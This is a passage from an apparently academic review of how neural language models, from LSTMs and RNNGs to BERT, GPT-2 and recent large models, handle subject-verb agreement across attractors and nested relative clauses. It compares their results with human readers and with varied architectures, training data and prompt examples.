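Shared words and simple measures of shared structure explained little of this. Sinha and colleagues think the models used the context to predict what kind of sentence would come next. If so, a model that assigns higher probability to errors after many similar errors has not lost the rule, because it must detect the error to continue the pattern. Researchers should therefore clear the context between test items, since earlier sentences can change the scores on later ones.

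### Whether a frequency effect counts against a rule

Wei and colleagues compare three kinds of learner. A perfect rule-follower would show no effect of word frequency. A learner that knew only particular words and pairs would fail on new pairs. A third would know the rule but sometimes misjudge whether a word is singular or plural, especially a rare one. BERT fits neither of the first two descriptions.

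They tested the third description with probes, small classifiers trained to read number from BERT's internal activations. Among verbs whose singular and plural forms were equally frequent, the probes often got the number of rare verbs wrong. The probes' combined errors on subjects and verbs roughly matched BERT's agreement errors, so BERT could have had the right rule but applied it to wrong information about the words.

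Wei and colleagues found that making the competing verb form more frequent increased BERT's agreement errors, but not the errors of a probe that predicted the verb's number from BERT's internal representations. The correct number was therefore available to BERT even when it chose the more common form. They leave open whether BERT has an agreement rule that a strong preference for the common form overrides, or has no such rule.

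Simple arithmetic shows how the first could work. Suppose a model adds its preference for the more frequent form to a fixed amount of evidence, m bits, for the form that matches the subject:

log₂ [P(v₊ | c) / P(v₋ | c)] = log₂ (f₊ / f₋) + m,

where f₊ and f₋ are the frequencies of the correct and incorrect forms. If m is 4, the model chooses correctly unless the wrong form is more than 16 times as frequent. It applies the same rule to every verb, but its errors still depend on frequency. If m varies from sentence to sentence, errors rise gradually as the imbalance grows.

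The subject affected BERT's choice of verb form even for the most unbalanced verbs, those with one form at least 16 times as frequent as the other. A model that relied on verb frequency alone would never choose the rarer form, but BERT chose it 37.5% of the time when it was correct and 2.2% of the time when it was not.

Another reply, from Lasri and colleagues, is that dependence on particular words need not mean that a model lacks grammar, because in some theories people's own grammatical knowledge consists of patterns that range from fully general to tied to particular words. Evidence from training also suggests that general and word-specific knowledge can develop together. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) did not test agreement, but studied how GPT-2 learned which nouns follow verbs like "give" and "go". Differences between classes of verbs appeared before or at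 the same time as differences between individual verbs.

To separate an overridden rule from a missing one, a researcher can measure how much the subject's number changes the model's preference:

E = log₂ [P(are | the keys to the cabinet) / P(is | the keys to the cabinet)] − log₂ [P(are | the key to the cabinet) / P(is | the key to the cabinet)].

Any constant preference for "is" or "are" cancels out. If E is about equally large for common and rare verbs, for seen and unseen pairs, and for invented nouns, the model has a general agreement rule that frequency sometimes overrides. If E drops to about zero outside familiar pairs, the model has learned agreement only for those pairs. Changing the number of "cabinet" instead of "key" measures the attractor's effect in the same way, and this effect should be close to zero if the model bases agreement on the subject.

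The invented-noun study comes closest to this test. Accuracy above 50% on a balanced set means that the choice of verb depended at least partly on whether the noun was "wug" or "wugs", so E can't have been zero throughout. It is harder to tell why accuracy was lower than with real nouns. The rule may work less well for unfamiliar words, or 15 examples may be too few for a model to learn firmly that "wugs" is plural.

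## Varying the architecture and the training data

A single model's agreement score gives little idea of why the model does well or badly. To find out, researchers keep the test sentences the same, change one thing about the model or its training text, and see whether accuracy on sentences with attractors changes. If two networks are trained on the same text and the one built around phrases does better than the one that only processes words in order, some of the preference for structure came from the design. If one network does better after being trained on different sentences, the preference came from the text.

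It is hard to change only the architecture or only the training data. Transformers usually split words differently from LSTMs, larger networks need different training settings, and retraining the same network from new random starting values can change its score. Some early conclusions turned out to depend on such details.

### Better-trained LSTMs

Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, reused the Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues (2016). They trained LSTM language models of several sizes on the same 3.2 million words. They also reran the large Google model and trained an LSTM that reads letters instead of words. The table gives the percentage of correct choices by number of attractors.

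| Language model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units, as reported in 2016 | 93.2 | 67.4 | about 50 | about 35 | about 30 |
| 50 units, retrained | 97.6 | 92.0 | 84.3 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| 150 units | 98.5 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 85.7 | 82.4 |
| 350 units | 98.7 | 97.0 | 94.3 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Google's model, rerun | 97.2 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 78.2 | 80.0 |
| Letter-by-letter LSTM | 98.8 | 94.5 | 88.2 | 79.6 | 72.2 |

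Accuracy with one attractor rose from 67% to 92% between the first two networks, although they are the same size. Kuncoro and colleagues' systematic search for good training settings probably accounts for much of the rise. Increasing the size from 50 to 350 units raised accuracy by only one point on sentences without attractors but by 21 points on sentences with four. A larger network seems to help mainly when it has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural across several nouns of the opposite number. According to Kuncoro and colleagues, perplexity differed by only about 10% between the networks with 50 and 150 units, even though errors with four attractors fell by half.

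In 2016, Linzen and colleagues found that Google's model made errors in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Kuncoro and colleagues reran the model and found errors in only 8%. Both groups sampled 500 sentences for each number of attractors, so the 20-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The two groups must have run or scored the model differently, but neither paper identifies the difference. Even in the rerun, the Google model did worse than a 350-unit network trained on Wikipedia, and Kuncoro and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained on news text.

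The letter-by-letter model had 1,800 units and received the plural "-s" as a separate input, which may be why it did best when there was no attractor. With four attractors, it did much worse than the larger word-based networks. Reading letters puts many more steps between the subject and the verb, so the network has to retain the subject's number for longer.

These scores probably overstate how well the LSTMs handle agreement. When presenting the work, Kuncoro and colleagues noted that the subject head is also the first noun in about 80% of the sentences with several attractors. They built a control set that removed this correlation and concluded that first nouns had confounded the LSTM's results. An LSTM can therefore beat the nearest-noun rule by a wide margin partly because it follows another word-order rule, matching the verb to the first noun.

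### Networks that build a tree

A recurrent neural network grammar, or RNNG, generates a sentence together with its phrase structure. It keeps a list of unfinished material, called a stack. For "the flowers in the vase are blooming", it works roughly like this:

1. It opens a sentence and a noun phrase, then generates "the flowers".
2. It opens further phrases for "in the vase" and generates those words.
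3. Each time a phrase is complete, it removes the parts from the stack and replaces them with one list of numbers that represents the whole phrase.
4. When it reaches the verb, the stack holds three items: the open sentence, the finished subject and an open verb phrase.

The finished subject is now next to the verb, and "vase" no longer has a separate entry. The network still has to learn to preserve the grammatical number of "flowers" when it combines the parts, because the procedure doesn't mark that noun as the head.

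Kuncoro and colleagues trained ten RNNGs and ten LSTMs. With two attractors, their accuracy was almost equal, at 94.5% for the RNNGs and 94.2% for the LSTMs. The RNNGs did better with three attractors (92.2% against 90.4%) and with four (91.1% against 85.9%). The RNNGs were slightly worse with no attractor or one, possibly because the steps that open and close phrases come between the subject and the verb.

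The RNNGs had an advantage because they had learned from sentences in which a parser had marked the phrases with brackets. To see whether the brackets alone would help, the researchers added them as extra symbols to the text given to an ordinary LSTM. It did about as well as an LSTM without brackets when there were several attractors, and worse than the RNNG. So the gain came from compressing each phrase into a single item, not from information about where phrases begin and end.

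Another leak was possible because the parser had read whole sentences, so its brackets before the verb could have depended on words after it. The researchers therefore derived the structure before the verb from left to right, without using later words. Errors with four attractors fell from 9.4% to 7.1%, which rules out the leak as the source of the advantage.

They also varied the order in which the network builds the tree. The version above opens a phrase before generating its words, while another generates all the parts first and then labels the phrase. With four attractors, the first version had an error rate of 8.9% and the second 9.7%. This difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the gap between either version and the LSTM.

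*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) compared more architectures and also varied the amount of text. The study trained an LSTM, an ON-LSTM (an LSTM biased towards nested phrases), an RNNG and GPT-2 on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million words of news. Architecture affected the average score across 34 sets of grammatical tests more than the amount of text did. One of the networks trained on phrase structure matched a purely sequential model trained on about 100 times as many words.

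Only three of the 34 sets tested subject-verb agreement. Models trained on only a million words did poorly on these, although the amount of training text had little effect on most other types of test. The range of corpus sizes was also narrow by later standards, so the finding that architecture matters more than data size applies to corpora of tens of millions of words at most.

Both studies found that perplexity predicted these differences poorly. In the 2018 comparison, the LSTM had a perplexity of 72.6 and the RNNG 77.9, but the RNNG was better with several attractors. In the 2020 study, the LSTM had a perplexity of 57 on the largest corpus and the RNNG 70, but the RNNG again had better grammar scores.

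### How the verdict on transformers changed

Early evidence suggested that transformers would be bad at agreement. Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the 2016 data and searched for the best settings for each. The LSTMs were more accurate, both as language models and when trained directly to predict the verb's number. The gap widened as the distance between subject and verb and the number of attractors grew. This was surprising because transformers have direct access to the subject.

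Tran and colleagues suggested that an LSTM learns the structure of its input because it has to compress everything into one memory. They concluded that researchers should not give up recurrence for efficiency where hierarchical structure matters.

In the paper, the LSTM had lower perplexity than the transformer (67.06 against 69.14) and also did better on agreement. Linzen's 2018 review nevertheless cited this comparison as a case in which the two measures favored different models. The RNNG comparisons are therefore better evidence that perplexity and agreement can diverge.

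In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) tested a plain transformer on the same task and got a more mixed result. They also tested their own design, which applies the same layer repeatedly. This adds a kind of recurrence over rounds of processing instead of over words. One version sets the number of rounds separately for each word. The table gives accuracy in percent by number of attractors. The first three rows are the best results Yogatama and colleagues had reported.

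| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.3 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 84.2 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 84.2 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 99.4 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 88.0 |
| Plain transformer | 97.3 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 91.7 | 90.1 | 88.3 |
| Universal Transformer, variable rounds | 99.4 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 94.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 |

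Here the plain transformer was behind the LSTM on easy sentences and level with it at four attractors, so the gap narrowed as the sentences got harder. The transformer's lead at five attractors is not reliable. By Kuncoro and colleagues' count, the 2016 test set has only 159 such sentences, so each score in that column has a margin of error of about five points. The Universal Transformer's lead over the network with a stack is unreliable for the same reason.

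In 2019 Yoav Goldberg tested BERT in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* and found much higher accuracy than earlier studies had found for LSTMs. The comparison is unequal because BERT, unlike those LSTMs, also receives the words after the verb, which can reveal whether the verb should be singular or plural. Some of BERT's lead could come from these words, but Goldberg's result alone doesn't show how much.

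GPT-2 doesn't have the advantage of seeing later words, but on the 2018 templates its largest version still did far better than Marvin and Linzen's LSTM. So that advantage doesn't explain why transformers are good at agreement.

GPT-2 was also far larger than that LSTM and was trained on far more text, so these scores can't show that attention is a better design for agreement than recurrence. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* comes closer to a fair comparison, since it trained every architecture on the same news text. GPT-2 had the lowest grammar scores of the neural models when trained on 1 or 5 million words and the highest when trained on 14 or 42 million. At the two larger sizes it roughly matched the published GPT-2, which was trained on more than 100 times as much text.

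But the researchers had kept the published model's vocabulary of word pieces, which its developers had derived from a much larger body of text. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on whole words instead, its perplexity stayed good but its grammar scores dropped sharply. The apparent effect of architecture was therefore at least partly due to how the model splits words.

The advice not to give up recurrence has not held up for models trained on large amounts of text. Transformers are now the standard design, and the large models tested on MultiBLiMP rarely got English agreement wrong. Tran and colleagues may still have been right about the models they tested, which were trained from scratch on a few million words. A design that favours structure helps more when there is so little training text.

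### How much text a model needs

In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (2019), Marten van Schijndel, Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen trained LSTMs of different sizes on different amounts of text and tested them with targeted syntactic evaluation. Larger networks and larger corpora both brought diminishing returns. They estimated that matching human performance would require an unrealistically large corpus, and argued for architectures that learn more from less data.

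A forecast like this extends a curve of model results, so it depends on how well the researchers trained those models. In *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well*, Bansal, Bhatt and Agarwal (2020) note that another group, again led by Kuncoro, got better accuracy in the same setting in 2019. Scores on these tests vary a lot with random starting values and tuning, which makes a long extrapolation risky.

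Developers now train models on trillions of words, so a corpus that was unrealistic in 2019 may be realistic today. Current models also score close to 100% on English agreement pairs of ordinary difficulty. These scores do not refute the forecast, which was about LSTMs, because the models that reached them were transformers that were also larger and trained on more text. Only an LSTM trained on a comparable amount of text would test the forecast directly. For practical purposes, though, the pessimism about scale was mistaken, because more text and larger models did raise agreement scores once the architecture had changed too.

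### Training only on hard sentences

If only attractor sentences distinguish the subject-head rule from the nearest-noun rule, a network might learn the right rule faster from those alone. Bansal and colleagues tried this with four kinds of recurrent network. They made two training sets of 97,842 Wikipedia sentences each. In one, 93% of the sentences had no attractor, as in ordinary text. In the other, every sentence had at least one. They trained each network five times on each set, both as a language model and as a classifier that labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

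The table gives the LSTM's accuracy in percent by number of attractors.

| Task and training set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, ordinary mix | 98 | 91 | 84 | 78 |
| Language model, attractor sentences only | 89 | 98 | 98 | 95 |
| Classifier, ordinary mix | 97 | 93 | 87 | 82 |
| Classifier, attractor sentences only | 60 | 98 | 96 | 97 |

The networks trained on hard sentences did very well on hard sentences and worse on easy ones. A network that had learned to find the subject head should do at least as well on easy sentences, where no other noun competes with it, so these networks must have learned something else. They can't have simply learned to choose the opposite number to the last noun, because more than 30% of the intervening nouns in the hard set shared the subject's number. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the networks had found subtler shortcuts, but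 don't identify them.

The language model's performance dropped much less than the classifier's. One likely reason is that a language model learns from every word in its training text. A sentence with an attractor before its main verb often contains other verbs that directly follow their subjects, so the text still included some easy examples of agreement.

The results on the 2018 templates weaken the objection that short sentences were simply unfamiliar to these networks. Accuracy on simple sentences fell from 99% to 86%, but it also fell on many longer sentences in which both nouns had the same number. These have the same structure as sentences in the hard training set and differ only in lacking an attractor. Accuracy across an object relative clause rose from 73% to 82%, so the LSTM's average over all the templates stayed at 78% and did not show these changes.

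Even when the LSTM trained on hard sentences gave the correct verb the higher probability, the margin was smaller. On simple Wikipedia sentences, the correct verb was on average 13 times as probable as the incorrect one, compared with 304 times for the LSTM trained on the ordinary mix.

The ON-LSTM did no better, because its mild built-in preference for nested phrases was too weak to overcome the lopsided training set. Its accuracy on sentences without attractors fell from 98% to 90%. When the researchers compared internal activations, the networks grouped by training set, and the ON-LSTM was hard to tell apart from the ordinary LSTM.

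### Training text that fits two rules

The opposite experiment removes sentences with attractors from the training text. The subject-head rule and the nearest-noun rule fit the remaining sentences equally well, so if the model favors one when tested on attractor sentences, that preference must come from something other than the training text.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen used this design in 2020 with networks that turn one sentence into another. In the agreement task, the network changes a verb from the past tense to the present, for example from "liked" to "likes" or "like". The past-tense form doesn't show number, so the network has to find the noun that determines it. According to Bansal and colleagues' summary, networks plausibly learned the structural rule only when they had a tree-based design and received the sentence's correct structure as input. An ordinary sequential network had no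 preference for the structural rule. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) concluded that transformers trained from scratch generalize according to linear word order.

Pretraining on a large amount of ordinary text might change how a model behaves. In *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers* (2023), Wilson, Zhou and Frank gave the tense task to versions of T5, a transformer that converts an input text into an output text. They trained each version further on 1,098 Wikipedia sentences, none with a noun between the subject and the verb. Then they tested it on template sentences with up to two such nouns, in prepositional phrases or relative clauses. To keep the outputs comparable, they supplied the correct words up to the verb and checked only whether the model ranked the singular or the plural form higher.

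The first group of 19 models ranged from 16 million to 364 million parameters, and all were pretrained on the same web text. Larger models made fewer errors in most conditions, especially with singular subjects. Even the largest made errors, and a noun next to the verb caused more of them than one further away. Pretraining had moved the models towards the structural rule, but the nearest noun still affected their choice of verb form.

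The type of training text also mattered. A second group of 13 models, all with 63 million parameters, were pretrained on between a million and a billion words. More text reduced errors overall, but five of the models were pretrained only on simple English, either speech from a database of children's language or the Simple English Wikipedia. For these five, more text led to more errors on singular subjects with a plural noun next to the verb. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the models had overfitted to simple sentences. With so few models, this result is tentative but worth following up.

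The lower error rates on plural subjects also need to be read with some caution. For singular verbs that the tokeniser splits, such as "like" and "s", the test supplied the first piece, which is also the whole plural form. A model could therefore appear to choose the plural even if it had given neither form much probability. Learning the more common answer can't explain the lower error rates, since 89% of the subjects in the tense training were singular.

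### Removing the evidence from ordinary text

In the tense experiment, the models had already seen many attractors in earlier training. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) removed the evidence from that stage too. They parsed Wikipedia and took out sentences with any noun phrase, singular or plural, between a subject and its verb. They also took out sentences with clauses nested beyond a set depth, since these could teach a model about structure indirectly. The remaining sentences were consistent with both agreement rules.

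They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch in two stages of 50 million tokens, going through each set eight times. The first-stage text was in English, German, Russian or Japanese, and either none or half of it came from sentences containing the evidence. The second-stage text was always English without the evidence. During the second stage the researchers froze the transformer layers, so the models could learn new words but not change how they combined them. Any difference between models trained with and without the evidence must therefore come from the first stage.

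They tested the models on English agreement with CLAMS, a large set of template sentences, and with the much smaller English part of MultiBLiMP. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over three training runs; chance is 50%.

| Language of the first stage | CLAMS, no evidence | CLAMS, with evidence | MultiBLiMP, no evidence | MultiBLiMP, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 69.9 |
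| German | 52.8 | 54.5 | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| Russian | 51.1 | 52.1 | 60.5 | 61.0 |
| Japanese | 51.2 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 60.5 |

A model trained only on English text without the evidence scored 56% on the templates. So a small transformer doesn't learn the subject-head rule when its training text is also compatible with other rules, which agrees with the experiments on tense. Including the evidence in the first stage raised the score by 5.5 points to 61.5%. The effect is clear but small, and the score is still poor.

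The effects were even smaller for the other languages. There was a statistically reliable gain from German on the templates but none from Japanese, in which attractors between a subject and an agreeing verb are very rare. On MultiBLiMP, only the gain from English was reliable.

The gain may not come entirely from evidence about agreement. The filter removed "the keys to the cabinets" along with "the keys to the cabinet", although only the second separates the two rules. The filtered text therefore contained almost no subjects followed by a phrase with another noun in it. A model trained on that text might fail the test because the construction was new, not because it had learned the nearest-noun rule. Removing only the sentences in which the two nouns differ in number would separate these explanations.

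Yamaguchi and colleagues then asked what carried the preference from one stage to the next. They repeated the English experiment with a separate set of word codes for each stage, so that "the" in the first stage and "the" in the second were unrelated symbols. The grammar was identical, and the transformer layers still came from the first stage. The gain on the templates shrank from 5.5 points to 0.8, too small to distinguish from zero. When the two stages shared just 1,000 codes, the gain was back to 5.8 points.

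If the models had stored an agreement rule independent of particular words, they should have been able to reuse it after learning the new codes. They could do so only with some familiar words as a link. The frozen layers may have made this harder than in ordinary training, and the models were small, so larger ones might rely less on familiar words. In models of this size, the preference for structure came from the training sentences and remained tied to the words in them.

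## Testing clauses nested inside clauses

A clause can contain another clause of the same kind, which can contain a third, and so on. Linguists call this recursion. "The keys to the cabinet are" is a weak test of recursion because a model can pass by tracking only whether the first noun is singular or plural.

The nearest-noun and first-noun rules each fail on a sentence with an object relative clause, such as "the farmer that the parents love swims", but a combination of the two works. A model could match "love" to the noun just before it and "swims" to the first noun of the sentence. It would then need to store only one noun's grammatical number across intervening words.

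### Two open dependencies at once

The dependency between a subject and its verb is open from the moment the subject appears until the verb arrives. A prepositional phrase inside the relative clause keeps two of them open over several words. The small numbers show which verb belongs to which noun:

The keys₁ [that the man₂ [near the cabinets] holds₂] are₁ on the table.

After "cabinets", a model must use the number of "man" for the inner verb, "holds", and then the number of "keys" for the outer verb, "are". "Keys" comes before "man" but its verb comes second, so the model also has to match each number to the right verb. The table shows the result of each of the two shortcuts for the inner verb.

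| Beginning of the sentence | Correct inner verb | Agree with the first noun | Agree with the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key that the man near the cabinet … | holds | holds | holds |
| The keys that the man near the cabinet … | holds | hold | holds |
| The key that the man near the cabinets … | holds | holds | hold |
| The keys that the man near the cabinets … | holds | hold | hold |

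The last beginning is the only one on which both shortcuts fail, because both of the other nouns are attractors for "holds". Both also fail when singular and plural are swapped, as in "the key that the men near the cabinet hold". Getting these sentences right would not prove that a model handles recursion, because remembering the grammatical number of two nouns would be enough.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) finds that training on nested clauses leads a language model to prefer rules based on sentence structure. Relative clauses vary in length, so short word sequences are a poor guide to which subject goes with which verb.

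### An LSTM with room for one number

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) used such sentences to test a prediction about Gulordava and colleagues' Italian LSTM. Earlier work had traced long-distance agreement in the English version to two of its 1,300 units, and the Italian network also relied on very few units. Other units also store grammatical number, but only until the next noun or verb overwrites it.

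The outer subject should therefore occupy the long-range units until its verb arrives. The short-range units can still supply the right number for the inner verb if it directly follows its subject, but neither set of units can do so if another noun comes between them. The researchers predicted that the network would then fail on the inner verb, even though that verb is closer to its subject than the outer verb is to its own.

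They tested four kinds of sentence, given here in English translation:

| | Inner verb next to its subject | Another noun in between |
|---|---|---|
| One dependency after the other | the son says that the boy loves | the son says that the friend next to the boy knows |
| One dependency inside the other | the son that the boy observes avoids | the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

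The sentences in the first row are controls. "Says" closes the first dependency before the second one opens, so the network never has to hold two grammatical numbers at once. Up to the inner verb, each control has the same structure as the nested sentence below it except for one word.

The researchers gave the LSTM 4,096 sentences of each kind and compared the probabilities of the two verb forms. They also tested 61 Italian-speaking psychology students, who read sentences one word every half second and pressed a key when they noticed an error. Each student saw 540 sentences, a third of which had a verb with the wrong number. The researchers counted each violation that a student missed as a human error.

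The next table summarises the results for sentences in which the two subjects differed in number. Chance is a 50% error rate.

| Verb | LSTM | Italian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Inner verb, controls | Almost no errors | Few errors, but more than the LSTM |
| Outer verb, nested | Better than chance | Fewer errors than on the inner verb |
| Inner verb, nested, next to its subject | Many errors, but better than chance | More errors than on the outer verb |
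| Inner verb, nested, another noun in between | Worse than chance | Slightly better than chance (p = 0.028) |

In the last case, the LSTM usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, as the prediction implied. People also found the inner verb harder than the outer one. The extra noun increased the effect of the mismatched subjects on the LSTM's errors, but it did not significantly increase this effect in people.

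Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the LSTM does not process nested clauses recursively. They left open whether people differ from it in kind or only in degree. The LSTM can handle one long dependency but fails on two, and people may handle two but fail on three.

The human advantage is also less certain than it seems from people scoring better than chance and the LSTM scoring worse. The LSTM chose between two verb forms, while people judged whole sentences. A reader who answered "incorrect" whenever a sentence was confusing would miss few violations, even without keeping track of either subject. The researchers reported errors on correct sentences separately but could not tell which verb had caused them.

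### Three extra words and a transformer

Transformers can draw on both subjects directly, so they might be expected to do better. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested eight of them. The English models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT. The other two models were Italian.

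On short nested sentences such as "the keys that the man holds are", the English transformers were nearly perfect on the inner verb. The largest GPT-2 was nearly perfect on the outer verb too, and the smaller ones got it wrong at most 20% of the time when the nouns differed in number. The English LSTM got the outer verb wrong more than 20% of the time in every condition.

The researchers then added a three-word phrase, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". All four GPT-2 models fell below chance on the inner verb when the three nouns were plural, singular and plural, as in the last row of the table of shortcuts. The RoBERTa models and the LSTM also fell below chance when the nouns were singular, plural and singular. All the left-to-right models stayed above chance on the outer verb. Millière (2024) reports in *Language Models as Models of Language* that the much larger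 GPT-3 also failed to beat chance in the hardest condition.

Lakretz and colleagues concluded that syntactic processing in transformers is "brittle" compared with that of humans, and that transformers share the LSTM's weakness on recursive structures. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021).

GPT-2's failure is narrower than the conclusion suggests. The model fell below chance in only one of eight conditions, and that condition also penalises a preference for plural verbs. The English models had this preference, since they made more errors when a verb's subject was singular. This may explain why GPT-2 passed the reverse condition, where the inner verb is plural. The two conditions together still show that the extra phrase reduced accuracy, but the below-chance score alone exaggerates the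 effect.

The comparison with people is weaker still, because no experiment tested both people and a well-trained transformer on the same sentences. The human results came from the earlier Italian experiment, and nobody tested people on the English sentences. The two Italian transformers scored below chance on the outer verb even in short nested sentences, and the researchers suspected that these models had too little training.

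### Practice for people, examples for models

Lampinen raised a different objection in a reply that first appeared in 2022. The Italian students had received instructions, 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and feedback after every answer. The transformers had received only the beginning of each test sentence, with nothing to indicate the task or the kind of sentence.

To even this out, Lampinen put complete example sentences in front of each test item. The tests used versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 transformer, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and prompts with either two or eight examples. Even two examples made a large difference. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that large models lose accuracy on nested clauses and that two examples reduce this drop considerably.

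According to Lappin's summary in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), with two examples the smaller Chinchilla model did at least as well as people and surpassed them on the more complex nested sentences. The larger model outperformed people on almost all the nested structures. Both improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen pointed out that even two examples gave the models less information than the human participants had received.

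Lampinen also reanalysed the human data. According to Millière, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after the practice session. Their advantage over the untrained models therefore depended partly on experience gained during the experiment.

### Do examples reveal an ability or supply it?

Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, and two sentences are far too few to teach English agreement from scratch. Chinchilla must already have learned which nouns are plural, how relative clauses work and which verb forms match which nouns. On this view, the examples only make the model assign higher probability to carefully written sentences with nested clauses.

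But examples can also teach a model a shortcut that works only on the test. If the examples have the same structure as the test sentences, a model could learn to match the first verb to the second noun, which would get every inner verb right without any understanding of clauses. Sinha and colleagues found that preceding sentences can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

*Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) shows more clearly what examples in the prompt can do, although it tested comprehension, not agreement. GPT-4 read sentences with up to four nested clauses, such as "the teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy", which has two, and answered questions like "Who saw who?" The examples always had the same number of nested clauses as the test sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

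| Verb in the question | Examples | One clause | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the innermost clause | 0 | 100 | 50 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| In the innermost clause | 5 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 84.5 |
| In the next clause out | 0 | – | 16.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| In the next clause out | 5 | – | 90.5 | 98 | 41 |
| In the next clause out | 25 | – | 99.5 | 100 | 84 |

Hardt noticed that a model could answer the innermost question by taking the two noun phrases just before the verb. The second question was meant to prevent this shortcut from working as easily, by making the model skip a verb and a noun phrase. A further test mixed noun phrases of two and three words, so that counting back a fixed number of words would fail. With five examples, GPT-4 then scored 99.5% on two clauses but 26% on four.

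Part of the gain from examples is unrelated to nesting. With examples, GPT-3.5 rose from 54.5% to 100% on sentences with just one nested clause. Learning the answer format could explain much of that rise, because an answer counted only if it matched the expected wording exactly. Examples did not help every model, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters fell from 45.5% to 9.5% on sentences with four nested clauses when it received five examples.

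For one or two nested clauses, the evidence suggests that examples mostly reveal an ability the model already has. The gains are large, they need very few examples, and the most obvious shortcut does not explain all of them. At four clauses, GPT-4 needed many more examples to do well on the second question, so it may have been learning part of the method from the prompt. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) suggests that there is no sharp distinction between revealing an ability and learning from the prompt. It treats agreement as a simple kind of learning from context, since a model uses an earlier word, the subject, to predict a later one.

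Lampinen's result does undermine the claim that transformers can't handle two open dependencies. It doesn't make the earlier scores wrong, because GPT-2 still preferred the wrong inner verb when it had no examples, and ordinary text rarely supplies any. A fair comparison of abilities would need to meet several conditions:

- People and models should see the same sentences in the same language, and both should choose between two verb forms.
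- Both should receive the same instructions and examples, with scores for the first few items reported separately.
- Some prompts should use examples with a different structure from the test sentences, so that the model can't copy a position.
- The scores should be separate for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

Millière adds that failures and high scores both need careful interpretation, since a model can fail because of the test conditions or score well by using a shortcut.

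### Newer models and deeper nesting

Most tests of nested clauses in newer models are about meaning, but a 2026 study by von der Malsburg and Padó included agreement inside object relative clauses. They found that the predictions of eleven transformers, each with at most 4 billion parameters, differed markedly from one another.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, came closer to testing people and models under equal conditions. They kept the tested structures out of the models' example prompts. Each person had two practice items and then answered a question about a single sentence, so people couldn't improve over the experiment. On sentences with two nested clauses, such as "the man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", GPT-5 answered 98% of questions correctly, compared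 with 32.3% for people.

The examples could not have given GPT-5 a pattern for these sentences. But the question was always about the innermost clause, so the shortcut that worried Hardt would work here too. People also read at a fixed pace and had five seconds to answer, and late answers counted as wrong. A model can refer to the whole sentence while it answers, so the 66-point gap reflects memory as well as grammar.

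Linguists often attribute people's trouble with nested clauses to limited memory rather than a gap in their grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that this kind of explanation doesn't apply to language models, because there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change their behaviour. Amouyal and colleagues' results count against this. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, accuracy on doubly nested sentences rose by 33 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 61 points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It fell by 27 points for the smallest Qwen model, so the extra steps help only models that can use them.

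Deeper nesting still caused errors in other large models from 2025. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash about sentences with one to six nested clauses. Without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% with one clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Half of the sentences described plausible events and half implausible ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. With one or two nested clauses, the models did about equally well on both kinds. From three clauses on, they did better on the plausible sentences, and the gap grew to more than nine points at six. The models therefore seem to have relied on meaning mainly at depths that people rarely use and that the agreement experiments never reached.

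## Testing gender agreement and languages other than English

English tests only a small part of what agreement can involve. Other languages let researchers test at least four things that English can't:

- **Gender.** Spanish adjectives, many French participles and Russian past-tense verbs change form with the gender of a noun.
- **Case.** In Russian, the ending of a noun often shows its role in the sentence, so an attractor may visibly not be the subject. English nouns look the same in either role.
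- **Word order.** A Spanish subject can follow its verb, which changes where the attractors stand.
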